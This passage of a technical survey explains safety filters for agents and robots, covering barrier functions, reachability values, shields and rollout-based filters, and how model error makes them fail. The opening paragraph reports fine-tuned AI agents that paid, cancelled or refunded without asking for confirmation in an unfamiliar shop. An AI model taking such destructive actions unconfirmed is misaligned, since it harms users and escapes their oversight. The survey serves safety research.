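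The habit transferred poorly to an online shop whose tools the model had never seen. Two versions of the fine-tuned model completed more of the shop's tasks than the original, but they paid, cancelled or refunded without asking 24 and 37 times in 547 tasks, compared with 7 times for the original. Both versions seem to have learned to ask for confirmation based on the office tools' names. Kovalenko and Redchych then wrote each tool's effect into its description and renamed some tools during training, which reduced the number to 19. Another version, trained to decline requests that its tools couldn't serve, became better at declining but made 64 unconfirmed destructive calls.

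## Invariants on the current state

A state-based invariant is a condition on the current state that must hold at every step. It suits a car on the road, which must avoid hitting anything from now on, and the simplest example is "the car is not in collision". A reversibility check instead tests whether an agent could return to where it was, which the car doesn't need to do.

A condition such as "the vase is unbroken" or "the car has not hit the wall" fails only once the damage is done. A car one metre from the wall and heading towards it at 10 m/s still satisfies the second condition. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) reports such a delay in a simulation where a robot arm reached for a block between two others and knocked them over. By step 14, the blocks had begun to tip and the arm could no longer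 stop them from falling, but a check for fallen blocks did not raise the alarm until step 28.

A useful condition has to fail while the agent can still prevent the harm. It must describe a controlled-invariant set, which is a set of states from which some available action always keeps the system inside the set. The states without a collision don't form such a set, because they include the one where the car is one metre from the wall and every available action ends in a collision.

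### Braking on a dry road and a wet one

A car with speed v and braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. It can therefore stop before an obstacle at distance d if

v² ≤ 2ad

Under full braking, both sides of this inequality fall by 2a for every metre the car travels. A car that satisfies the rule can therefore keep satisfying it until it stops, so the set is controlled invariant.

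Suppose the obstacle is 20 m away, the car is travelling at 10 m/s, and it can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10 m to stop, so it passes the test with 10 m to spare. On a wet road where it can only brake at 2 m/s², it needs 25 m. Even if it brakes immediately, it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. But if the formula still contains a = 5, the test compares 100 with 200 and the car still passes. If the car doesn't brake until the test fails, 10 m from the obstacle, it crashes at 7.7 m/s.

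The error is in the number 5, which is a forecast of how the tyres will grip the road ahead. The sensors measured the distance and the speed correctly. The check reads only the present state, but its formula contains a model, which puts it in grade 3. A cautious designer could always use a = 2, but the car would then have to stay 25 m from obstacles on dry roads, where 10 m would be enough.

The check has to apply to the state that the proposed action would lead to, which requires a one-step forecast. With steps of a tenth of a second, the car moves a metre per step. At 10.5 m it still satisfies the dry-road rule, but after one more step at the same speed it is at 9.5 m and can no longer stop in time.

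### Control barrier functions

Engineers usually describe a safe set by a function h that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that, under mild conditions, a system without controls stays inside exactly when h is not decreasing anywhere on the boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the modern version, which adds controls and covers the whole set. The function h is a control barrier function if in every state x there is an action u with

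ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. An action may reduce h quickly deep inside the set, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it. Some earlier definitions didn't let h fall anywhere, which would stop a car from using up any of its spare distance.

For an agent that acts in steps, the condition becomes

B(next state) ≥ α · B(current state)

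where B is the barrier function and α is now a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Let B be the car's spare stopping distance, d − v²/(2a). On the dry road it is 10 m. With α = 0.9, each action may use up at most a tenth of what is left. Holding the speed for a tenth of a second leaves 9 m, which is just allowed, while accelerating at 2 m/s² would leave 8.6 m, which is not. One step later the minimum is 8.1 m. Holding the speed again would leave only 8 m, so the car has to brake gently, at about 0.5 m/s². With α = 0 it could keep its speed until the last possible step and then brake with full force.

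A safety filter based on this condition looks for the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed. For the systems that Ames and colleagues consider, the condition is linear in the control, so a computer can solve this problem quickly at every step. The condition also applies outside the set, where it requires the system to move back towards safety, which helps when noise or a small modelling error pushes the system out. The car can't benefit from this because full braking only keeps its margin constant, so if it is 5 m short of stopping distance, it stays 5 m short.

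The hard part is finding a barrier function. Ames and colleagues describe a way to build one from an evasive manoeuvre β, such as braking or swerving:

h(x) = min over t ≥ 0 of ρ(φ(t, x))

The function ρ measures how far a state is from violating the constraint, and φ(t, x) is the state the system reaches from x after following β for time t. If ρ is the distance to the obstacle and β is full braking, the smallest distance along the way is d − v²/(2a), the same margin as before. The braking rule therefore uses a formula, derived in advance, for the result of the rollout.

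Few systems have such a formula. The filter can instead simulate the manoeuvre for a limited time whenever it needs h, which moves the check from grade 3 to grade 4. It then also has to estimate how h changes with each state variable, which takes a lot of computation for large systems. The result also depends on the chosen manoeuvre. If β is braking, a car counts as unsafe when it is too close to stop, even if it could easily swerve.

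### The Hamilton-Jacobi safety value

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability removes this dependence by considering every possible policy. It starts from a margin function l(z), which is negative if the state z is a failure. The safety value V(z), which *CrossSafe* (2026) defines in this form, is the best result that any policy can achieve for the worst moment of the trajectory:

V(z) = max over policies of the minimum over time of l

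It satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(next state) }

Suppose a trolley rolls through three positions with margins of 2, 1 and −1, where the last is the bottom of a staircase. If it can't stop, the value V is −1 in all three positions, even though the first two margins are positive. If it can stop in the first position, the value there is min{2, max(2, −1)} = 2. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failures. The same calculation also gives a fallback action, the one that leads to the highest value.

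A robust version assumes that an adversary picks the worst disturbance at every step, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If the road may turn wet at any moment, this version gives the braking rule with a = 2. The rule protects only against the disturbances its designers included.

Computing V on a grid is infeasible for large systems, so researchers approximate it with reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a long safe drive could make up for a crash at the end. The safety value takes a minimum instead, but the resulting equation can have more than one solution. If the trolley stays in the first position, for example, the equation is V = min{2, V}. The correct value of 2 satisfies it, but so do 0 and −5. A learner that started with an estimate of −5 would never correct it.

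Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with a discount factor γ:

V(z) = (1 − γ) · l(z) + γ · min{ l(z), max over actions of V(next state) }

Now V = 2 is the only solution for the stationary trolley, and each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The learner takes an observed or simulated step, computes the right-hand side from its current estimates, and moves its estimate for the state towards the result. If the actions are continuous, a second network learns which action has the highest value. Fisac and colleagues checked this method against exact solutions for small systems, then applied it to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

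Discounting can make an unsafe state appear safe. Suppose the margin stays at 2 for n steps, after which the system is certain to fail and the margin is −1 from then on. The discounted value is then 2 − 3γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive for n ≥ 41, so a filter that checks only the sign would pass a state from which failure is unavoidable. Raising γ to 0.999 lets the filter detect such failures up to about 405 steps ahead. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues, and the discounted value approaches the exact value as γ approaches 1. But *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticizes some discounted versions for changing the meaning of the original value.

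Learning V also takes a lot of experience, some of it dangerous. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as a difficulty for any agent that must stay safe while it learns. Researchers therefore usually learn V in a simulator or a world model.

### Shields

Shielding is the counterpart of these methods for systems with finitely many states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety rule and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of what the environment may do. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". The rule and the abstraction are each expressed as an automaton, a finite set of states with instructions for moving between them after each observation and action. The rule's automaton enters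 an error state when the rule is broken.

Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. The tank must not overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The water level alone isn't enough to check this last requirement, so the automaton also tracks the time since the valve last switched. The "current state" of a shield can therefore include a summary of the past.

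The algorithm combines the two automata into a game. The environment picks the next observation, the agent picks the next action, and the agent loses if the rule is ever broken. The winning region contains every state from which the agent can keep from ever losing, whatever the environment does within the limits of the abstraction. This region is a controlled-invariant set, and the shield allows only actions that keep the game inside it. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds at the maximum inflow would raise the level from 93 to 99 litres, but from 94 it would reach 100, and the tank might overflow.

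A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. With replacement, the agent may never learn to stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule if the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, and that the shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation under the abstraction. The abstraction contains no probabilities, so the shield treats a one-in-a-million accident the same as a certain one.

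They tested shields in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine with limited oxygen. Shielded agents broke none of the rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Most shielded agents also learned faster. In *Seaquest* the learning agent saw only the screen, but the shield took its inputs directly from the simulator's state.

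The guarantee ends when the abstraction proves wrong. If the tank fills at 3 litres per second, which the model rules out, the game enters a state that counts as a win for the agent. The proof depends on this convention because no strategy can prepare for every conceivable environment. The agent can never lose from that state, so the shield allows every action from then on, and the agent has no protection unless an engineer adds a separate fallback.

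### Learning the safe set from images

People can recognise spilled sweets in a picture, even though they can't write a formula for the spill in terms of camera pixels. Nakamura and colleagues use this ability in a latent safety filter. A world model compresses each camera image into a latent state, a long list of numbers, and predicts how actions change it. People label images that show a failure, and a classifier trained on these labels supplies the margin l. Reinforcement learning then approximates V entirely inside the world model, so the real robot doesn't have to risk further failures. When the robot acts, the filter predicts the latent state one step ahead and checks its value V. If the value is too low, the fallback policy takes over.

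In a simulated driving task with a known solution, the image-based fallback kept the car safe from 240 of the 250 starting states where this was possible. A version given the exact position and heading did so from 246. In a hardware test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The world model was trained on 1,300 recordings, including 150 of deliberate spills. A policy that lifted the bag by the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four spills, only one sweet fell out.

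The filter worked equally well with Skittles bags of other colours. It didn't prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With one of them, it began to intervene before the spill but too late to stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the model's predictions of how a bag moves no longer applied. If so, the filter failed for the same reason as in the example of the car on the wet road, where the state looked familiar but the dynamics had changed.

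This filter also intervenes only at the last moment and then overrides the task policy completely, which can leave the task unfinished. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) use V as a barrier function so that the filter can make smaller corrections earlier. V must then fall gradually as danger approaches, but a classifier's output jumps from "safe" to "failure", which makes V jump too. They therefore trained the classifier with a penalty on steep changes, which needs no additional labels. They also trained V on equal amounts of cautious and task-oriented behaviour, because a value learned only from cautious actions is unreliable for the actions the task policy proposes.

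The filters were tested on the Skittles task with a policy that had learned both safe and unsafe ways to lift the bag. Each row of the table covers 60 trials.

| Filter | Spilled | Never lifted the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the fallback | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, smooth classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

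All three filters prevented every spill, but the switching filter didn't increase the number of safe lifts. Overall, it replaced spills with trials in which the robot got stuck. The smooth barrier function more than doubled the success rate because it could steer the arm towards a better grasp.

The experiment also shows why a designer might prefer a stored value to a simulation. The filter chose among thousands of candidate actions, and looking up the values of 7,600 took about 10 milliseconds. Predicting each action's next state before evaluating it took 115 milliseconds for 30 actions, and the computer ran out of memory at 50 actions.

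Both filters have to learn a new value function whenever the constraint changes. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let a user specify the constraint with a picture while the robot is running. If z is the current latent state and c the latent state for the picture, the margin is

l(z; c) = −similarity(z, c)

and the state counts as a failure if l is at or below a threshold δ. A small additional network first transforms the latent states so that similarity reflects what matters for safety, such as the positions of objects. During training, the method picks random images from the world model's data and treats each one as something to avoid. The resulting value function takes the constraint as an input, so a new picture requires no retraining.

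The threshold δ comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to limit the error rate. The user labels pairs of images as similar or not, and the method sets δ so that it misses at most a chosen share of similar pairs, such as 10%. The guarantee assumes that new pairs resemble the labelled ones, and it covers only the similarity measure, not errors in V or the world model.

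In the simulated driving task, AnySafe kept the car safe in 92.4% of runs, averaged over 50 different constraints. A filter trained and tested on a single constraint achieved 90.8%, and AnySafe without the additional network achieved 83.6%. In a hardware test, a person steered a robot arm that swept chocolates across a table, and the constraint picture showed where the chocolates must not go. The chocolates came closer to that region than the threshold allowed less than 2% of the time. AnySafe also recognised a forbidden region, located between two others, that none of three fixed filters detected. It was tested only with constraint pictures from the world model's training data, and learning the similarity measure required detailed labels of object positions.

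### What the guarantees assume

The theorems behind barrier functions, safety values and shields show that an agent that starts inside the safe set can stay there if the assumed dynamics are correct. The wet road, the fast-filling tank and the stiff bags each break this assumption. Errors can also make a filter too strict. When Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained a world model on data from a car that had never turned right, the filter rejected states where a right turn would have avoided the obstacle. Learned versions of these methods have no formal guarantee for the physical robot, since the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

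The theorems also assume correct sensing. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate without letting the wax get hotter than 72 °C. A filter with an ordinary colour camera left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera lifted it every time. A classifier that saw only colour images was right for 87% of them, but this figure was misleading because most images were safe. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, its accuracy was 63%.

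A third filter used infrared images during training but only colour images in operation. It kept the robot safe by lifting the pan in all 20 trials, but it often interrupted the task earlier than necessary, and the temperature at which it lifted the pan varied widely. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still couldn't estimate how hot the wax was.

If the encoder gives a safe and an unsafe state the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) quantifies the share of safe actions the filter must refuse as a result. The paper groups similar latent states and actions into cells and defines the overlap as the share of safe actions that fall in cells also containing an unsafe action. If a recording has 200 safe actions and 50 of them are in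 such cells, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 25% of the safe actions to block every unsafe one.

A simulated navigation experiment compared three ways of using safety labels: training a classifier on top of an existing world model, including the labels when training the world model, and training a separate safety encoder. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. With all three filters calibrated to the same limit on missed dangers, its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and led to the most goals reached. A separate encoder can recover details that the world model discarded, but not those that the camera never recorded, such as the temperature of the wax.

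Finally, somebody has to specify the failure set. For the water tank this was a formula, for the Skittles a set of labelled images, and for AnySafe a single picture. Each is easier to provide than the one before, but a person still has to think of the failure first. A permission rule for a software agent, such as never writing outside one folder, is easier to enforce than a rule about cars, because the agent can always comply by not writing.

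Several safety rules can also be harder to satisfy together than separately. Suppose a car moving at 10 m/s is 15 m from an obstacle. It can stop in 10 m if it brakes at 5 m/s². A second rule limits its braking to 3 m/s² because a truck is close behind, and at that rate it needs 16.7 m. The car can avoid the obstacle or stay within the braking limit, but not both. Ames and colleagues raise this issue for cars that run cruise control and lane keeping at the same time. The designer has to compute one safe set for all the rules and repeat the calculation whenever someone adds a rule.

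## Safety filters that simulate ahead, and model error

A safe set computed in advance has to cover every state the agent might reach. For a robot in unfamiliar buildings, that means every arrangement of walls and furniture. A rollout-based filter instead checks one state at a time. When the agent proposes an action, the filter uses simulation to check whether a fallback policy could still keep the agent safe after taking it.

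### Keeping a way out

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a simple version of such a filter. The designer supplies a fallback policy and a set of states, such as standing still, in which that policy is certain to keep the robot safe forever. At each step, the filter predicts the state after the proposed action and simulates the fallback from there for up to N steps. If the simulation reaches one of the known safe states without breaking a constraint, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it executes the fallback.

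The car on the dry road, which needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s, is now travelling at that speed 11.5 m from an obstacle. The driving policy proposes holding the speed for a tenth of a second. In the simulation, the car is then 10.5 m away, brakes, and stops half a metre short of the obstacle, so the filter allows the action. At the next step, the policy proposes the same action. This time the simulated car starts braking at 9.5 m and hits the obstacle, so the filter rejects the action and brakes. The previous simulation started braking from exactly this state and stopped the car in time.

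Bastani's safety proof generalises this argument. If the robot starts in a state from which the fallback works, it only moves to other such states, because either the filter has just checked the new state or the robot has moved one step along a fallback trajectory that was already safe.

A horizon N that is too short makes this filter more cautious, whereas it makes an impact penalty's inaction rollout miss delayed harm. Braking from 10 m/s takes 20 steps, so a 15-step rollout would end with the car still moving at 2.5 m/s, and the filter would reject the action because it hadn't found a safe ending. The filter doesn't need to simulate past the horizon, because it accepts an action only if the rollout ends in a state known to stay safe.

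The fallback doesn't have to be reliable either, since the filter tests it in simulation before depending on it. For a walking robot, Bastani suggests training one policy to stop the robot and using a second to keep it upright. The robot rarely has to stop completely, because the filter returns control as soon as a proposed action passes.

He tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while keeping a pole within about 9 degrees of vertical. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy kept the pole up even without a filter. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unfiltered policy visited were safe, while the filtered policy stayed safe. A filter without the policy for coming to a standstill was also safe, but the cart hardly moved. These results assumed accurate sensing and a perfect model without random events. *Robust Model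 Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random disturbances.

### Searching for a plan

A filter with a fixed fallback can miss other safe manoeuvres, such as swerving, just as a barrier function built from a single manoeuvre can. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) use an optimiser to search for a safe manoeuvre. Their predictive safety filter finds a plan of N actions that respects the constraints, ends in a known safe set, and has a first action as close as possible to the one the agent proposed. If the proposed action can itself begin such a plan, the filter leaves it unchanged.

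When the optimiser finds no full-length plan, the filter follows the rest of the last plan it found, which still leads to the safe set, and keeps searching for a new one.

With an imperfect model, the real system drifts away from the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for this by tightening the constraints more for later steps. The limits at step i of the plan shrink by the fraction

εᵢ = ε · (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2))

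where ε is the allowance for one step and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback can correct a deviation. In their experiment ε was 0.02 and ρ was 0.99. The limits shrink by 2% after one step, 20% after ten and 38% after twenty, which was the length of their plans. With the same values, nothing would be left of the permitted range after 58 steps. Model error thus puts a ceiling on how far ahead such a filter can plan.

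The filter also keeps its plans out of regions where the model is too uncertain. If the model error is small enough for the chosen tightening, and a plan exists at the start, the system stays safe with a probability the designer sets.

In the test, a simulated pendulum had to learn to swing from hanging to upright, at 180 degrees, without ever passing 185. The filter started with data only from around the hanging position. After eight attempts, the pendulum reached the top without having broken the limit, and the filter intervened less as its model improved. The same learning algorithm broke the limit when it ran without the filter.

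These guarantees depend on assumptions about the model, and Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. Other designs accept a high probability of safety instead of certainty. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), a learned model predicts a region that should contain the true state with 99.99% confidence, and the fallback has to bring this whole region back to safety.

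### When the fallback is too timid

Bastani's filter can also reject a safe course of action because it tests only what would happen if the agent switched to its fallback after one step. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, demonstrate this with a simulated robot in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway passes through repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's fallback is to hide in a pocket in the side wall. Beyond a certain distance from the pocket, it can't get back before the obstacle comes through again. The filter therefore keeps sending the robot back to the pocket, even when it has plenty of time to reach the goal.

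An alternative called gatekeeper simulates the task policy for longer before switching to the fallback. It tries many switching times and keeps the latest one that ends safely. In the hallway, the robot using gatekeeper waited in the pocket for the obstacle to pass, then continued to the goal. Gatekeeper left the task policy in control 87.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% for Bastani's method and 28.8% for a barrier function built from the same fallback. The robot didn't reach the goal with either of the other two. On a simulated highway, those two filters made the vehicle change lanes to avoid a danger that didn't exist, while gatekeeper let it drive straight on. Each result is an average over five runs.

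*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead improves what happens after the filter rejects an action. A planner looks for a recovery that also makes progress on the task and keeps the system in states from which the ordinary fallback would work.

Gatekeeper is less restrictive because it relies on more of its simulation. In the hallway, it searched up to ten seconds ahead, so the robot needed an accurate forecast of the obstacle for that whole time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that all three methods depend on the accuracy of the model.

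### Stored values and rollouts on the same car

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* directly compared a precomputed check with a rollout. The experiments used a small car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated benchmark tasks. In one task, the car drove to a goal while avoiding four pillars and the surrounding walls. In the other, it earned points for circling quickly without crossing a wall.

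Both filters used the same learned fallback. The value-based filter looked up a learned safety value and blocked the proposed action if the value was too low. The rollout-based filter simulated the action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action if the car came almost to a stop.

The rollout-based filter had no safety violations in either task across all five training runs. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either of the two learning methods that had no filter.

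The difference arises because only the value-based filter relied on a learned estimate of safety. A neural network had learned this estimate from experience, with no guarantee that it was right for every state. If the network overrated a state's safety, nothing else in the filter would catch the error. The rollout needed no such estimate, because a stationary car among fixed pillars and walls stays safe indefinitely. If the learned fallback was poor, the simulated car failed to stop, and the filter blocked the action. Errors in the fallback could therefore make the filter too strict, but not unsafe. The fallback hadn't been trained to stop the car, but it had learned to slow down near obstacles or turn on the spot.

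The value-based check only looked up a number for the current state and action, but that number was itself a forecast, and a less reliable one than the explicit simulation. This counts against simply preferring checks on the present state.

However, the advantage depends on the simulated car behaving like the real one and on a known safe state being within reach. The experiment didn't test a filter with a wrong model. Stopping is safe among fixed pillars, but not in Kim and colleagues' hallway, where a stationary robot outside the pocket gets hit.

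The paper's theorem explains why a filter needn't reduce performance. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. An agent that learns with such a filter can still take any safe action, so its best policy is as good as the best safe policy without the filter. Neither filter in the experiments was perfect, because one missed some dangers and the other could block safe actions when the fallback was too slow to stop.

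### How errors grow along a rollout

If errors are independent, a model that is right 98% of the time per step makes at least one error in about 45% of 30-step rollouts (1 − 0.98³⁰) and 87% of 100-step rollouts, the length used in Safety Gymnasium.

Real errors are not independent, because each prediction is the starting point for the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the growth with a number L, the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two nearby states. If the model adds a new error of at most ε per step, the error after H steps is at most

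ε · (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

If a model adds 1 mm of error at each step of a 30-step rollout, and each step can multiply the existing error by up to L = 1.1, the total can reach 16 cm. If L is 0.9, old errors shrink as new ones arrive, and the total never exceeds 1 cm. Consistent with this, *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) found that the system's own dynamics influence the size and shape of prediction errors more than any other factor studied. For example, a balancing pole is hard to predict for long because small differences grow as it falls.

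Model error affects a safety filter less than one would expect from these numbers. An error matters only if it changes the filter's decision, and a misplaced wall on the far side of the room usually doesn't. The filter also starts a new rollout from the latest observation at every step, so the errors of one rollout don't carry over into the next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists returning to observed evidence in this way among the useful remedies, but finds that none of them eliminates the problem.

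Restarting the simulation from the observed state helps least when the model makes the same mistake every time. If the model overestimates the tyres' grip on a wet road, each new rollout will start from the correct position but predict that the car will stop sooner than it really will. The filter needs some way to detect that its model is wrong.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Such errors also affect filters that don't run long simulations when they act. The latent safety filter of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, which later papers call LatentSafe, learned its safety value inside a world model, so the value contains the model's errors.

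*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained on images of a simulated car that had never entered one of two forbidden regions. When the model simulated the car driving into that region, the predicted images showed the car suddenly jumping to a safe place. A safety filter trained on such rollouts would learn to treat the region as harmless.

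The UNISafe method treats the model's uncertainty as a danger in itself. Several networks learn to predict the next latent state from the same data, and the filter measures how much their predictions differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the predicted state counts as a failure, just as a collision does. UNISafe includes these failures when it learns the safety value.

UNISafe separates disagreement among its networks from ordinary randomness by subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual predictions from the uncertainty of the combined prediction. Suppose a block may fall left or right. If every network gives each side a 50% chance, the difference is zero because the combined prediction is no more uncertain than the individual ones. If half the networks give left a 100% chance and the other half give right a 100% chance, the difference is large. The first case reflects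 randomness in the fall itself, while the second reflects gaps in what the networks have learned.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Without a filter, it failed in 41% of 1,000 trials. LatentSafe reduced this to 30% and UNISafe to 20%, though UNISafe intervened in 38% of the steps, compared with 7% for LatentSafe. In a test with the simulated car, UNISafe recognised 95% of the unsafe states with its calibrated threshold but only 43% with a slightly higher one. Seo and colleagues also warn that a model can be wrong about situations that resemble its training data, where the networks would not be expected to disagree.

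*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a method that checks the safety value rather than the model. ACoFi records the predicted value of each action, then computes the value again from the new state after the next observation. If the predicted value was 0.6 and the new value is 0.4, the filter overestimated safety by 0.2. ACoFi raises the threshold that the agent's actions have to pass after repeated overestimates, and lowers it after a run of accurate predictions.

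In a Safety Gymnasium task with 1,000 steps per run, the learned value fell below zero in an average of 140 steps with a fixed-threshold filter and in 20 to 54 steps with ACoFi, depending on the error rate the user allowed. Both filters reduced the number of goals reached per run from six to about one. The safety figures count steps that the learned value rates as unsafe, not collisions, so they are wrong if the learned value is wrong.

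### Comparing predictions with observations

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measure the model's error directly. At each step, the world model predicts the next latent state ẑ. When the next image arrives, the encoder infers a latent state z from it, and the distance between the two is the error:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

The filter uses recent errors to decide how far to trust the next prediction. It draws a ball around the predicted state and evaluates safety at the worst point inside:

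V̄(ẑ) = min V(z), over all z within distance q of ẑ

Suppose the safety value is 0.5 at the predicted state and the filter intervenes at 0.15 or below. If the lowest value within a small ball around that state is 0.35, the action passes. If larger prediction errors expand the ball to include a state with a value of 0.05, the fallback takes over. The filter finds the worst point by gradient descent, without training a new value function.

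Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius q. The user chooses how often the error may exceed the radius. If the choice is 20% of steps, the filter starts from the 80th percentile of past errors. With Cao and Bansal's settings, this percentile rises by four points after each error larger than the radius and falls by one after each smaller error, so it holds steady when one error in five exceeds the radius. Five errors in a row above the radius raise the percentile from 80 to 100, and the radius then jumps to a fixed maximum taken from errors in earlier recorded runs. The filter also uses this maximum at the start, when it has little data.

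Cao and Bansal first tested their filter on a simulated car. The world model had learned from 1,500 trajectories on an ordinary surface. In the test, the car entered a slippery zone that made it move 1.5 times as fast, with an obstacle ahead. The car crashed with LatentSafe, UNISafe and ACoFi. With Cao and Bansal's filter, the prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, the ball grew, and the fallback steered the car away in time.

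UNISafe's warning signal hardly changed between entering the slippery zone and the crash. All its networks had learned from the same trajectories, in which the car always moved at normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction. UNISafe computes the disagreement score from the current latent state and the proposed action, and never checks it against where the car ends up. A map of the score showed no noticeable difference between the inside and the outside of the zone.

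ACoFi uses the next observation only to look up another safety value from the same learned function. That function had learned from rollouts at normal speed, so it rated the new state as safe too. For several steps after the car entered the zone, the second value was at least as high as the first. ACoFi's error score therefore stayed at zero and the threshold didn't adapt, even though both values were wrong for that road.

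### A vase and a tomato

The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 trajectories, of which 1,286 ended in failure. Even without any deliberate change, the model's errors were large enough that LatentSafe intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures of all the methods in this setting, and its success rate was comparable to the others'.

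Cao and Bansal then made the model worse, either by changing the length of its time steps or by delaying its images by up to four steps. Their filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the fewest failures because it often halted the robot. UNISafe classed many states as unfamiliar and therefore unsafe, and its fallback couldn't find a way out of them. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption. Cao and Bansal consider an unfinished task less serious than a broken vase, since the robot can try again.

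In the hardware test, a real arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded arm movements under three conditions. The first matched the training data. In the second, the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, and in the third, the images reached the model ten steps late. Each condition had 20 recordings that would normally fail and 20 that would normally succeed. The researchers ran each of the four filters on all of them, for 480 runs in total. A run counted as a rescue if the filter prevented a failure.

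| Filter | What makes it more cautious | Slippery car | Sudden jerk | Late images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSafe | nothing | crashes | few rescues | at most half as many rescues as Cao and Bansal |
| UNISafe | its networks disagree | crashes | many rescues | at most half as many |
| ACoFi | its safety values disagree | crashes | few rescues | at most half as many |
| Cao and Bansal | predictions miss the observations | avoids the obstacle | many rescues | most rescues |

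All four filters rescued many of the throws in the first condition. UNISafe handled the jerk well because the movement was unlike anything in the training data. Late images lacked this signal because each one looked normal. UNISafe's main weakness was that the robot could stall, as it had in the simulation. This couldn't happen with the recordings, because a replayed movement continues regardless of what the filter does.

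### What observation can and cannot correct

The slippery car example shows how an observation can correct a simulation. The filter only had to detect that the car wasn't where the model had predicted, without identifying why the car was faster or learning a new model.

This correction depends on current observations. The arm ran at 15 steps per second, so images that were ten steps late showed the scene as it was two-thirds of a second earlier. Suppose a car moving at 10 m/s has the same delay and needs 10 m to stop. When the image shows an obstacle 15 m away, the real distance is 8.3 m. A correct braking rule applied to that image would let the car continue even though it can no longer stop in time. The system therefore has to correct the observation by simulating the car's movement since the image was taken.

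Cao and Bansal's filter can't distinguish model errors from camera errors. It becomes more cautious whenever the model's predictions don't match the camera's images, and in the tomato test this was the right response to both kinds of error. But when little is moving, a delayed image looks much like a current one, so the filter may not detect the delay.

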